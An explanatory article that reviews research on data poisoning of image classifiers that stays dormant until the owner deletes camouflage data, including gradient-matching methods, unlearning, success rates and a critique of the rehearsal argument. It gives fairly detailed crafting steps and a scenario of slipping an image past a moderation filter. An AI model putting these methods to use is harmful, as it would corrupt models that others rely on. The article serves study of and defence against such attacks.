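# Data poisoning that stays dormant until training data is deleted

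## Data poisoning, data deletion and what makes a poison dormant

In data poisoning, an attacker adds crafted examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker intends. A dormant poison lets the model behave normally after training and makes it misbehave only once its owner has deleted part of the training data. The deletion may be routine, as when a contributor asks for it and the owner complies. Researchers have built and measured such attacks since 2022, mostly on small image datasets made for research.

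*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with the example of a social media platform that uses a classifier to block unsafe images. An attacker wants to get a sexually compromising picture of a politician past the classifier. Before the platform trains it, the attacker contributes two sets of images, all of which look harmless. The poison set pushes the classifier towards labelling that one picture safe, and the camouflage set cancels this effect as long as both sets are in the training data. The classifier trained on all the data therefore works correctly and would block the picture. Shortly before an election, the attacker asks the platform to delete the camouflage images. When the platform retrains without them, nothing counteracts the poison set, and the classifier lets the picture through.

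The scenario is invented, and Di and colleagues tested their attack on public research datasets, not on a moderation system. But it illustrates why they think a dormant poison may be more dangerous than an ordinary one. An ordinary poison starts to work when the owner trains and deploys the model, and the attacker has little control over that date. The attacker can choose when a dormant poison starts to work by filing a deletion request.

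### What poisoners want

Poisoning is possible because most organisations get at least some of their training data from the internet, vendors or their users. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from the mail its user receives. A company floods the user with spam that contains a competitor's name. The filter comes to associate the name with spam and then discards the competitor's real offers too. Security researchers described this kind of attack as early as 2008.

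Researchers classify poisoning by its aim. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. The crude way is to swap labels, for example by labelling pictures of dogs as parrots and vice versa. Indiscriminate poisoning requires a large change to the model, so *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) frames the problem as how an attacker who controls 1% of the training data might raise the test error by 10%.

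Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen test input, such as the politician's picture, which the attacker does not alter. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a hidden rule that assigns any input carrying a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has picked. In the best-known demonstration, which Cinà and colleagues describe, a traffic-sign classifier labeled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow sticker on them. A backdoor attacker has to put the trigger on the input but, unlike a targeted attacker, does not need to know the input in advance.

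Attacks also differ in whether they change labels. A dirty-label attack gives the crafted points wrong labels, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and anyone who looks at the image can see the error. A clean-label attack keeps the labels correct and changes the images slightly. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) explains that this can work for backdoors because the perturbation makes the image hard to classify by its ordinary features, so the trigger is the easier cue for the model to learn.

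Poisoned points are usually called clean if they "appear to be labeled correctly according to an expert observer", a definition that *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* takes from earlier work. Di and colleagues admit that this definition is subjective. In their own experiments, they instead limit the change to each pixel to 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and assume that a human checker would still give the image its original label.

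### Why services delete training data, and how they do it

Privacy law is the main reason for deleting training data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data erased. Whether this right extends to models already trained on the data is less settled, but Di and colleagues read guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (2020) and a US Federal Trade Commission case (2021) as signs that it may. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists other reasons for deletion, including outdated or incorrect records and copyrighted material. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) adds security, since an owner who discovers poisoned data will want to remove its influence. Deletion is therefore a standard remedy for ordinary poisoning,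 even though it also activates dormant poison.

Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning changes the model so that it behaves as if the deleted points, called the forget set, had never been in the training data. The remaining points are the retain set. Training is partly random because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary between runs, so one dataset yields a distribution of possible models. Under the strict definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), unlearning succeeds when training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set gives the same distribution of models as training on the retain set alone.

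This definition does not restrict what the retain set contains. If it contains a poison set, perfect unlearning produces the same model as an ordinary poisoning attack. Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoning from their problem, which is reasonable because their concern is privacy. Under this definition, the platform in the moderation example makes no technical mistake. It removes every trace of the camouflage images, as the attacker hoped.

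The most direct method is to retrain from scratch on the retain set. This clearly removes the forget set, but the owner has to repeat the full training run for each deletion request or batch of requests.

Sharded retraining takes less computation than full retraining. In SISA, the scheme of Bourtoule and colleagues, the owner divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. When a point is deleted, only the model whose shard held it needs retraining. The owner also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves the parameters before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last version that had not yet used the deleted point. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of purchase records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers,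 and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points. Full and sharded retraining both count as exact unlearning.

Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and adjusts the parameters of the existing model. Gradient ascent is the simplest case. Training lowers the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, by moving the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. To forget a point $z$, the owner moves them the other way:

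$$\theta' = \theta + \beta\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on $z$, and $\beta$ for the size of the step. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that one step of the right size comes close to retraining for linear models and for small two-layer networks, provided the training points are nearly at right angles to one another. Outside such settings the method can destabilise the model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) therefore pairs gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and uses smaller steps for the former.

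An influence function yields a better-informed step. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took this tool from classical statistics to estimate how a model would change if one of its $n$ training points were absent:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters that retraining without $z$ would give, and $H$ (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent. The factor $H^{-1}$ rescales it so that the parameters move farther in directions where the loss on the other points rises less steeply. Adding this quantity to the parameters is called an influence-function update.

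The same reasoning gives the effect of the deletion on any single test input:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that the model does worse on the test input once $z$ is removed. Let $z_{\text{test}}$ be the politician's picture with its correct label, "unsafe". A good camouflage image has a large positive value, because the classifier then depends on that image to classify the picture correctly.

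The formula assumes that the loss has a single, smoothly curved minimum, which is not true of deep neural networks. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and argued that they stay useful for networks. Later authors are more cautious. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) emphasizes the assumption, and Wang and colleagues warn that the estimates can become unstable in deep networks. The formula also requires a lot of computation. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) bases a deletion method for linear models on this update, and the work of inverting $H$ grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Larger models therefore need approximations to $H^{-1}$, in addition to the approximation already in the formula.

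### Dormancy defined

A precise definition of a dormant poison needs three models. Let $D$ be the clean data, $P$ the poison set, $C$ the camouflage set (which may be empty) and $F$ the forget set that the attacker names. Write $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning method. Then

$$\theta_{\text{clean}}=A(D),\qquad \theta_{\text{full}}=A(D\cup P\cup C),\qquad \theta_{\text{after}}=U(\theta_{\text{full}},F)$$

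The first model is trained on clean data alone, the second is trained on all the data, including the attacker's, and the third is the model the owner has after the deletion. In the moderation example, $F=C$ and the platform retrains from scratch, so the third model is $A(D\cup P)$.

The poison is dormant if two conditions hold.

1. Normal before: on the inputs the attacker cares about, $\theta_{\text{full}}$ gives the correct answer, as $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ does, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs is about the same.
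2. Harmful after: on those inputs $\theta_{\text{after}}$ gives the attacker's answer. In a targeted or backdoor attack its accuracy on ordinary inputs also stays about the same; in an indiscriminate attack the loss of accuracy is itself the harm.

Activation is the passage from the first state to the second. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, state the conditions for backdoors in symbols. With $x$ an input, $y$ its true class, $B(x)$ the same input with the trigger added and $y_t$ the attacker's class, they require

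$$f_{\text{full}}(x)=y,\quad f_{\text{full}}(B(x))=y \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{\text{after}}(x)=y,\quad f_{\text{after}}(B(x))=y_t$$

Only the last term differs. No real model satisfies these equations for every input, and experimenters measure how often each one holds.

The first model, the clean one, is needed to rule out accidents, even though the owner only ever possesses the second and third. One of the classifiers in *Hidden Poison* gets nearly one test image in five wrong with no attacker involved, and if it would have misclassified the target anyway, the error can't be attributed to the poison. The third model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the poison when the owner uses an approximate deletion method. Wang and colleagues describe "catastrophic unlearning", in which a large deletion sharply degrades the model whichever points are deleted. A careful experiment would therefore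 also delete the same number of ordinary points and check that the harm does not appear.

An attacker can activate the poison in two ways, which differ in the choice of $F$. The first is to get the owner to delete the points that held the poison back, as in the moderation example. The second is to get the owner to delete poison points crafted so that the update that removes them does the damage. Exact retraining blocks the second way if there is no camouflage and $F=P$, because the retrained model is then $A(D)$, the clean model. In that case, the attack can work only if the owner uses an approximate method whose result differs from $A(D)$.

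Some attacks on unlearning fall outside the definition. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes poisoning that raises the error of an approximate unlearning method past a set threshold, which forces the model's owner to retrain it fully. The owner loses computing time, but the model's predictions need not change, so the poison is not dormant in the sense used here.

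Liu, Ye and colleagues distinguish people who contribute data, people who may request deletion and people who use the finished service. A dormant poison requires one person, or several people cooperating, to fill the first two roles. This requirement is easy to meet because privacy law gives the right of deletion to the people who supplied the data. Crafting the poisoned points requires more knowledge and access. Di and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design of the victim's model and can compute gradients on a trained copy. An attacker without that access can train a surrogate model, a private stand-in for the victim's, and hope that points that work on the surrogate also work on the victim's model.

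### How experimenters measure it

The main measure for backdoors is the attack success rate (ASR). The experimenter adds the trigger to test inputs from every class except the attacker's target class and records the share that the model assigns to the target class. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The activation gap is the ASR after the deletion minus the ASR before it.

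The gap is convenient but easy to misread. If one backdoor rises from 2% to 52% upon deletion and another from 45% to 95%, both have a gap of 50 points, but only the first was dormant. The second was already diverting almost half of all triggered inputs when the owner deployed the model, and a tester who happened on the trigger would have noticed. Reports of the gap therefore need to include both rates. The natural starting point for the attack success rate is also above zero, because a clean model misclassifies some images as the attacker's class. A ten-class model that is 90% accurate and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes already has an attack success rate of about 1%.

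A targeted attack on one image either works or fails, so experimenters repeat it with different targets to measure how often it works. Di and colleagues report two rates. Poisoning succeeds if the model misclassifies the target when trained without the camouflage. Camouflaging succeeds if the model trained with the camouflage classifies the target correctly, and they count this only over trials in which poisoning succeeded. The attack needs both, so the camouflaging rate alone can overstate its success. In their test of one network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, poisoning succeeded in 25% of trials and camouflaging succeeded in all of those, so the complete attack worked in a quarter of trials.

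### The several meanings of stealth

Researchers call their attacks "stealthy" or "undetectable" for different reasons, and an attack can be stealthy in one respect but conspicuous in another.

Unchanged overall accuracy is the weakest of these. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, reserves 10,000 images for testing, so each test image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. In one experiment, Di and colleagues merged the ten classes into "animal" and "machine" and trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between two classes. Trained on clean data, it classified 8,163 images correctly, an accuracy of 81.63%. If an attack turned one target from right to wrong and changed nothing else, the count would fall to 8,162 and the accuracy to 81.62%.

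No owner would notice that. When the poison points were crafted by gradient matching under the larger of two perturbation limits, poisoning succeeded in every trial, yet the poisoned classifiers averaged 81.65% accuracy, slightly above the clean one. Their accuracy varied by about 0.03 points from run to run, three times the effect of misclassifying the target. The target also need not be in the test set. A private picture of a politician would not be, so misclassifying it would not change the measured accuracy. Benign accuracy likewise fails to reveal a backdoor because ordinary test images do not carry the trigger.

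Accuracy does shift when the attacker alters a large share of the data. Di and colleagues altered about 13% of the training images in Imagenette and a companion set of dog breeds, and accuracy moved by up to 7%. In the support vector machine experiment, the share was 0.6%. Steady accuracy is therefore evidence that the attacker changed little of the data, but it is not evidence for or against an attack on a single target.

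A poison is dormant in the strict sense when the model does not show the target behaviour at all. Before the deletion, the politician's picture gets the label "unsafe", and an image with the trigger gets its true class. This is a stronger property than steady accuracy, because even a test on the target picture or an image with the trigger would reveal nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues give dormancy as the main reason for building such attacks, because an ordinary backdoor is active as soon as training ends, however well the attacker has hidden the trigger, and an inspection of the trained model may expose it before the attacker uses it.

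The training points can also be inconspicuous to a different observer, the person or program that screens incoming data. Keeping the perturbations small and using few points both help with this. A point may look natural and still have the wrong label, as in the simplest camouflage that Di and colleagues tried, which added a second copy of each poison image with the opposite label. This hid the target behaviour in a good part of the trials. However, as Di and colleagues point out, a filter that removes any image present under two labels would have removed both the poison and the camouflage.

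The attacker's last step is the deletion request. To pass as ordinary, it should name only a few records, all of which the requester submitted and the owner used in training. Zhao and colleagues criticise an earlier clean-label attack because its forget set included data that the attacker had not contributed. A service that checks requests against its records would have rejected that request. When a request names only the attacker's own data, the owner has much less reason to refuse it, apart from any legal grounds that may apply.

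## Camouflaged poisoning aimed at one test image

Di and colleagues introduced deletion-activated poisoning in *Hidden Poison*, which they posted in December 2022 and revised in July 2024. They used gradient matching, an existing method of targeted poisoning, to craft both the poison and the camouflage that hides it.

### The four steps and the threat model

The attack follows the four steps of the moderation example. The attacker contributes $P$ and $C$, and the victim (the model's owner) trains on $D\cup P\cup C$. The attacker then asks the victim to delete $C$, and the victim retrains from scratch on $D\cup P$. The target image never appears in the training data.

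Three numbers describe the attacker's power. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The other two, $b_p$ and $b_c$, are the sizes of the poison and camouflage sets as percentages of the clean data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a $b_p$ of 0.6% is 300 images. In their experiments, Di and colleagues altered images already in the training set instead of adding new ones for convenience, and expected this to make no qualitative difference.

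The attacker needs the architecture of the victim's model and gradients from a trained copy, so Di and colleagues do not claim that their attack is black-box, which would mean it works without such access.

### Two nested optimisation problems

Let $x_{\text{tar}}$ be the target image, $y_{\text{true}}$ its correct label and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants. The attacker adds a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to each poison image $x_i$ and leaves its label $y_i$ alone. The best perturbations solve

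$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\big((x_{\text{tar}},y_{\text{adv}}),\theta(\Delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}L\big((x_i+\Delta_i,y_i),\theta\big)$$

The sum covers the $N_1$ images in $D\cup P$. No entry of $\Delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, and $\Delta_i=0$ for every image outside $P$. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal, a model with a low loss on the target image under the wrong label, and the right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training.

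The camouflage problem has the same form:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\big((x_{\text{tar}},y_{\text{true}}),\theta(\Delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{j=1}^{N_2}L\big((x_j+\Delta_j,y_j),\theta\big)$$

Here the sum covers all $N_2$ images in $D\cup P\cup C$. The poison images stay fixed, and the attacker can change only the camouflage images. The attacker now wants the model to label the target correctly.

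Researchers call such problems bilevel because one minimisation sits inside another. Solving them directly is infeasible for a deep network because the attacker would have to compute how each small pixel change alters the outcome of the whole training run.

### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (*Witches' Brew*, 2020) found a substitute that needs much less computation. They start from an unconstrained attacker, who would put the target image itself into the training set under the wrong label. Every training step would then move the parameters towards the wrong answer on the target. A clean-label attacker cannot do that, but can look for inconspicuous images whose gradients approximate the gradient of the mislabelled target. If the gradients matched exactly for all parameter values, training on the poison would have the same effect as training on the mislabelled target.

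No set of small perturbations achieves this for every $\theta$ the victim's model passes through during training. Geiping and colleagues therefore ask only that the two gradients point the same way, and only at one setting of the parameters, those of a model trained on clean data. The attacker minimises

$$\phi(\Delta)=1-\frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta L((x_{\text{tar}},y_{\text{adv}}),\theta_{\text{clean}}),\;\sum_{i\in P}\nabla_\theta L((x_i+\Delta_i,y_i),\theta_{\text{clean}})\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta L((x_{\text{tar}},y_{\text{adv}}),\theta_{\text{clean}})\big\|\;\big\|\sum_{i\in P}\nabla_\theta L((x_i+\Delta_i,y_i),\theta_{\text{clean}})\big\|}$$

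The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The loss $\phi$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

To craft the poison, the attacker picks images whose true label is $y_{\text{adv}}$ and adds random perturbations to them. A standard optimiser then adjusts the perturbations to lower $\phi$, and after each step the attacker cuts any perturbation larger than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. The attacker can repeat this from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest $\phi$.

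A short calculation shows why alignment is enough. Write $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for the loss on the target under the wrong label, $g$ for the gradient of the victim's training loss, and $\omega$ for the angle between $g$ and $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$. One training step of size $\alpha$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\alpha g$, and for small $\alpha$

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g)\;\approx\;L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\,\|g\|\cos\omega$$

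As long as the cosine is positive, each step that lowers the victim's training loss also lowers the attacker's. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and the alignment persists, training ends at a point where the attacker's loss is stationary. They call persistent alignment their strongest assumption, because the attacker enforces alignment at only one parameter setting. To check it, they tracked the cosine while training a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. The cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after the first phase on clean data.

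Di and colleagues craft the camouflage in the same way, with two substitutions. The label on the target becomes the correct one, and the model becomes $\theta_{\text{pois}}=A(D\cup P)$, which the attacker trains privately on the clean data plus the finished poison:

$$\psi(\Delta)=1-\frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta L((x_{\text{tar}},y_{\text{true}}),\theta_{\text{pois}}),\;\sum_{j\in C}\nabla_\theta L((x_j+\Delta_j,y_j),\theta_{\text{pois}})\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta L((x_{\text{tar}},y_{\text{true}}),\theta_{\text{pois}})\big\|\;\big\|\sum_{j\in C}\nabla_\theta L((x_j+\Delta_j,y_j),\theta_{\text{pois}})\big\|}$$

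The victim will retrain on $D\cup P$ after the deletion, so $\theta_{\text{pois}}$ lets the attacker privately preview the resulting model. The attacker looks for camouflage images that would correct this model's mistake. These images come from the target's own class, so in the moderation scenario they would be unsafe pictures, correctly labeled as unsafe, with no visible tampering.

The cosine compares directions and ignores lengths. A low $\psi$ therefore means that the camouflage pushes the model in the right direction, but not that the push is strong enough to outweigh the poison or weak enough to leave everything else unchanged. The attacker has to balance the two effects through the sizes of the poison and camouflage sets, and checks the balance by training a model on all the data.

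The camouflage also requires more of the attacker than the poison does. Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet, which has more than one million images, using a publicly available pretrained model and less than four hours on a graphics processor (GPU), without training an ImageNet classifier to craft the poison. Crafting the camouflage requires $\theta_{\text{pois}}$, which comes from training on the attacker's own poison. Nobody publishes such a model, so the attacker needs the victim's data, or something close to it, and the means to train on it.

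### Exact cancellation by flipping labels

In one special case the camouflage needs no optimisation. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, that the model outputs a score $f(x,\theta)$, and that the victim trains with the linear loss $L((x,y),\theta)=-y\,f(x,\theta)$. For every poison point $(x_i,y_i)$, the attacker puts the same image with the opposite label, $(x_i,-y_i)$, into the camouflage set. The victim's total loss is then

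$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{D\cup P\cup C}L &= -\sum_{D}y\,f(x,\theta)\;-\;\sum_{i\in P}y_i f(x_i,\theta)\;-\;\sum_{i\in P}(-y_i)f(x_i,\theta)\\
&= -\sum_{D}y\,f(x,\theta)\;-\;\sum_{i\in P}(y_i-y_i)f(x_i,\theta)\\
&= -\sum_{D}y\,f(x,\theta)\;=\;\sum_{D}L
\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the total loss into clean data, poison and camouflage. The second pairs each poison point with its flipped copy. The losses in each pair sum to zero, leaving only the loss on the clean data. This holds for every $\theta$, so the gradients are also equal everywhere, and training on all three sets is equivalent to training on $D$. Once the victim deletes $C$, the poison terms no longer cancel and remain in the loss.

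The cancellation depends on the loss being linear in the score. With the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, which is common in two-class problems, an image that appears under both labels contributes $\log(1+e^{-f})+\log(1+e^{f})$. The slope of this sum in $f$ is $\tanh(f/2)$, which is zero only at $f=0$, so the pair pulls the image's score towards zero, where the model gives both labels equal probability. With more than two classes, there is also no single opposite label to flip to.

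The hinge loss that Di and colleagues used for their support vector machine, $\max(0,\,1-yf)$, is an intermediate case. A flipped pair, meaning two copies of an image with opposite labels, contributes a constant 2 while the score stays between $-1$ and $1$, so it has no influence on training there. Outside that range it contributes $1+|f|$ and pulls the score back. Flipping should therefore work well on this classifier, though not perfectly. Flipping is also the easiest camouflage to detect, because it adds duplicate images and wrong labels.

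### Results on CIFAR-10

The support vector machine classified images as animals or machines, with 100 poison images (0.2%) and ten trials per setting. With label flipping and $\varepsilon=8$, poisoning succeeded in 70% of trials and camouflaging in 71.5% of those, so the complete attack worked in five of the ten trials. At $\varepsilon=16$, the rates were 100% and 40%, so it worked in four. With gradient-matched camouflage, the complete attack worked in seven of ten trials at both settings, with rates of 70% and 100% at $\varepsilon=8$ and 100% and 70% at $\varepsilon=16$. However, this method used 200 camouflage images and label flipping used 100, so the comparison is uneven.

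Di and colleagues write that the attack was more than 70% effective in most of these experiments. That fits the separate success rates of the two stages better than the success rate of the complete attack, which never exceeded 70%.

The more demanding test used all ten classes and six neural networks, with 300 poison and 300 camouflage images and $\varepsilon=16$. Each network had five trials. The last column is the product of the two rates.

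| Network | Poisoning succeeded | Camouflaging succeeded, of those | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 100% | 80% | 80% (4 of 5) |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 75% | 60% (3 of 5) |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 75% | 60% (3 of 5) |
| ResNet-34 | 80% | 50% | 40% (2 of 5) |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 25% | 20% (1 of 5) |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 33% | 20% (1 of 5) |

The full attack worked in 14 of 30 trials. Poisoning alone worked in 24, so camouflage was the weaker stage. When camouflage fails, the poison is active as soon as the victim deploys the first model, so the attacker still gets the misclassification but can't control when it happens.

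The main text of *Hidden Poison* reports a camouflaging rate of 70% or more for both VGG networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but the appendix gives 50% for ResNet-34.

Five trials are too few to estimate a network's success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 95% after three successes in five trials, and about 1% to 72% after one. The table therefore cannot establish that ResNet-50 resists the attack better than ResNet-18, even though camouflaging was less frequent in deeper ResNets.

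Di and colleagues also tested what happens on ResNet-18 if the victim collects only some of the attacker's images. They removed a random share of both sets before training. The complete attack worked in 60% of trials with 5% of the images removed, 20% with 10% removed, 80% with 20% or 30% removed, and 20% with 40% removed. These results are very noisy, since losing 10% of the images can hardly hurt the attack more than losing 30%. They suggest that the attack can survive some losses, but five trials per setting are too few to show how many.

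Average accuracy changed little for most of the networks, as dormancy requires, but it rose for the two with the weakest results. ResNet-50 went from 81.02% with clean data to 84.62% with poison and camouflage, and MobileNetV2 went from 82.79% to 85.47%. Chance or some difference in training between the clean and tampered runs is a more likely cause of these gains than tampering with 600 images, and either would make the clean models a poor baseline for these two networks.

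### Larger images, other methods and several targets

Imagenette and its dog-breed companion, Imagewoof, have larger images than CIFAR-10 but far fewer of them, about 9,000 each for training. Di and colleagues altered 6.3% of the Imagenette images for the poison and another 6.3% for the camouflage, about 1,200 images in total and twice the number they used on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, poisoning succeeded in 40% of trials and camouflaging in half of those, so the complete attack worked in 20%. On Imagewoof, where each set made up 6.6% of the data, poisoning succeeded in 50% of trials and camouflaging in 75% of those, so the complete attack worked in 37.5%. With VGG-16 on Imagenette, the complete attack worked in 25% of trials.

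The stated number of seeds is five, but five trials cannot produce a rate of 25% or 50%, so the number of trials behind some of these figures is unclear. The figures are also harder to interpret as evidence of dormancy, because an owner who compared the new model with an earlier one could notice the accuracy changes of up to 7% on these datasets.

The scheme also works without gradient matching. Di and colleagues tested it with Bullseye Polytope, which makes the network's internal representation of the poison images resemble that of the target. They used an easier setting, in which the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a final linear layer. Poisoning succeeded in nine of ten trials. Camouflaging also succeeded, completing the attack, in six of those nine when the camouflage set was as large as the poison set, and in seven when it was twice as large.

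In principle, an attacker can target several images at once by including the gradients of all the targets in the matching loss. Di and colleagues tested this in a limited set of CIFAR-10 experiments, keeping the poison and camouflage sets at 1% of the data each and dividing both among the targets. With two targets, poisoning succeeded 70% of the time and camouflaging 40%. The rates were 36% and 33% for five targets, and 21% and 15% for ten. If the second rate again counts only successful poisonings, the complete attack worked about 28%, 12% and 3% of the time. Di and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective with several targets, but this overstates the result for ten.

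### Can the attacker rehearse?

Di and colleagues answer the low success rates with an argument about rehearsal. The attacker can craft many candidate pairs of poison and camouflage in private, test each on models of their own, and submit only a pair that works. If each try succeeds with probability 20%, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 0.89$$

They therefore argue that a low success rate adds to the computing time an attack needs but is not a fundamental barrier. The time needed is modest. In their unoptimised implementation, crafting either the poison or the camouflage for CIFAR-10 took about an hour and a half, and each training run took about 45 minutes. A full rehearsal involves crafting the poison, training on it, crafting the camouflage and training on everything. That takes about four and a half hours on one GPU, so ten rehearsals take about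 45 hours.

The arithmetic is right, but whether it applies depends on why four tries in five fail. Three extreme cases illustrate this, all with an average success rate of 20%.

- The outcome depends only on how well the crafted images turned out. Rehearsal then finds a good set, and the attacker's chance rises to 89%.
- The outcome depends only on the target, so that one image in five is easy and the rest are impossible. An attacker with a fixed target gains nothing from further tries, and the chance averaged over targets stays at 20%.
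- The outcome depends only on luck in the victim's own training run. Every candidate passes a rehearsal one time in five and then works on the victim one time in five.

Only the first case supports the argument, and the reported success rates don't show which of the three cases holds. Each random seed in *Hidden Poison* determined the target image as well as the starting images for the poison and camouflage, so trying a new seed also meant changing the target. An attacker who wants to release one particular picture has to keep trying with that same picture.

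Later evidence shows that success depends a good deal on the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching on 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, which made 900 attacks, and tested each attack on eight freshly initialised networks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded all eight times and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

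The difficulty of attacking an image was partly predictable. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how consistently the models classified each image during training. Among aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified images and 93.83% of the time on the 50 least consistently classified. An attacker who can choose among several images could use this measure to pick an easy target.

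This variation always weakens the rehearsal argument. If $p$ is the success rate for a given target, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so easier targets raise the average chance by less than harder ones lower it. With an average $p$ of 20%, the attacker's chance is 89% if all targets are equally hard, and lower if they differ. Xu and colleagues measured poisoning without camouflage, so success rates for the complete attack may vary more or less than theirs.

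The poison, at least, appears to work reliably despite random variation in the victim's training. Geiping and colleagues crafted one poison set for each of ten targets and tested each set on eight newly initialised networks. On ResNet-18 the poison worked in 90% of runs, so a set that works in the attacker's own test will probably work again on the same architecture. The test must use the victim's training recipe, however. In one comparison, the poison's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the images during training and the attacker had not allowed for it. When the attacker applied the same changes while crafting the poison, the success rate was 91.25%.

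A camouflaged attack depends on this luck twice. The victim trains once with the camouflage and once without it, and the model must classify the target correctly the first time and incorrectly the second. If each outcome has a 90% chance and the two are independent, the attack works only 81% of the time. The attacker can estimate both chances by training more private models on a promising candidate, which takes about an hour and a half for each extra pair of runs. Rehearsal therefore gives an advantage to an attacker who knows the victim's set-up well and has a target that isn't too hard, and the 89% figure assumes both of these conditions.

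### Transfer to a different network

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to craft the poison and camouflage sets on a surrogate model. Di and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by crafting both sets on one architecture and training the victim on another, counting a trial as a success only if both poisoning and camouflaging worked. They report that the attack transfers, but they ran only three trials for each pair of architectures, which is enough to show that transfer can happen but too few to estimate how often an attacker could rely on it.

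Larger tests of the poison alone suggest that it matters how closely the attacker's network matches the victim's. Geiping and colleagues crafted poison on ResNet-18 with a 1% budget and $\varepsilon=8$ and averaged the results over 100 scenarios. The poison worked on 45% of ResNet-18 victims, 36% of MobileNetV2 victims and only 8% of VGG-11 victims. Crafting it on six networks at once, two of each kind, raised the rate on VGG-11 to 35%, with ResNet-18 at 49% and MobileNetV2 at 38%. An attacker who can guess a few likely architectures can therefore recover much of the loss by training more models. A camouflaged attack requires even more training, because the camouflage also needs poisoned versions of those models.

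Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the model's design. For the single target they tried, the attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs and was the top prediction in one. Only that run would count as a successful poisoning by the standard of *Hidden Poison*, and it involved no camouflage.

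Di and colleagues left a black-box version of their attack and camouflaged backdoors as open questions. Later work on both started from *Hidden Poison*. One example is *ReVeil* (2025), a backdoor attack in which the attacker prepares the poison and camouflage without access to the victim's model.

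## Hidden triggers released by deleting camouflage samples

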